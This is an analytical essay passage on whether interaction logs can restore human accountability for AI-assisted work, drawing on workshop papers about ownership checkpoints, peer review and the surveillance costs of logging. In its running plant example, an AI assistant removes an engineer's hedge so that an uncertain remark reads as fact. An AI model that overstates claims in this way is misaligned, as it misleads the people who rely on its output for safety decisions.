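Some researchers doubt that better records can restore accountability. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a workshop on collaboration with AI, argues that colleagues hold one another accountable partly because they watch ideas form. They can ask why someone holds a view and see whether the person can defend it. If people develop their ideas in conversation with an AI, there may never have been a boundary between their contribution and the AI's for a log to record.

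The organizers planned an exercise to demonstrate this. Groups would receive a final report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with AI agents. They would try to work out who thought of the central framing, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should be accountable if the main claim proved wrong. In their proposal, the organizers predicted that the log would not answer these questions definitively. But they would write the materials themselves, so the exercise would illustrate their argument without testing how often real logs fail.

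*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper for the same workshop, applies the objection to peer review. A reviewer might submit an AI's criticism of a paper after checking it and agreeing with it, or without understanding it. The log could be identical in both cases, because it would record where the criticism came from but not whether the reviewer could defend it.

This is a serious objection to using a log as proof of endorsement. The log could show that the manager opened the engineer's remark and spent two minutes on the page, even if the manager had no idea why the engineer believed the valve was new. More detailed logging would not show what the manager understood.

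The objection is much weaker for many factual claims. Imteyaz and colleagues accept that documentation works when human and AI contributions remain separable, as when an AI checks grammar or reformats a document. The valve claim is separable too, even though the AI reworded it, because the engineer supplied the month in one message and the assistant removed the hedge in the next. In a case like the West Midlands one, if the idea that a group of fans is dangerous emerged over weeks of conversation, it may be impossible to say who originated it, but still easy to find out who introduced a false fixture as evidence.

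The workshop's last question, about who should be accountable, is the only one that a complete log could not settle, for the reasons given in the discussion of blame.

### Ownership checkpoints

Ye suggests that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take responsibility for corrections. These *judgment ownership checkpoints* would not require a record of every prompt. In peer review, they might cover the assessment of a paper's novelty and the final recommendation, and in journalism, the interpretation of sources.

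At the plant, the obvious time for such a conversation is before anyone cancels a safety inspection. A colleague could ask the manager why they believe the valve is new. If the manager said, "The dashboard says so," the colleague could ask where the dashboard got it. This would test whether the manager knows where the claim came from, which a log can't do. But the conversation works better with a log, because without one the manager might not be able to answer the second question.

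Ye does not report a trial of these checkpoints, and they could easily become a formality. Draft One already prompts officers to type their name under a statement that they reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy. This resembles a checkpoint, but nobody has to question the officer. A useful checkpoint needs someone who can challenge the answer and has the authority to delay the decision, so an institution could run only a few.

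### Surveillance, concealment and cost

Records that protect a worker after an accident can also be used against them in everyday work. An employer could count how often an engineer says "I think," or treat heavy use of AI as laziness. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues because they might look lazy or careless. If people lose credit for disclosing AI use, they have reason to use private tools that leave no record. A plant's detailed logs could then be misleading, because they would miss the AI use that people most wanted to hide.

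Ye recommends not automatically penalizing people who disclose AI assistance, while still distinguishing help with wording from handing over a judgment they were supposed to make. The plant could also collect less, since tracing the valve claim requires only the engineer's sentence and the assistant's version, not the rest of their conversation. It could display "shift engineer, from memory" on the dashboard and keep the name in a restricted log. That would reduce the fear of public blame, but the manager would need another way to reach the engineer.

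Wang and colleagues warn that detailed tracing also increases storage, complexity and the amount of human labelling, and they suggest matching the detail to the risk. But an engineer at the end of a shift cannot know which remark will later lead someone to cancel an inspection. The plant would therefore have to save the speaker and exact words for every factual claim that enters a report, which is cheap. It could leave the expensive work, such as rerunning the assistant or sending someone to look at the valve, until somebody wanted to act on the claim.
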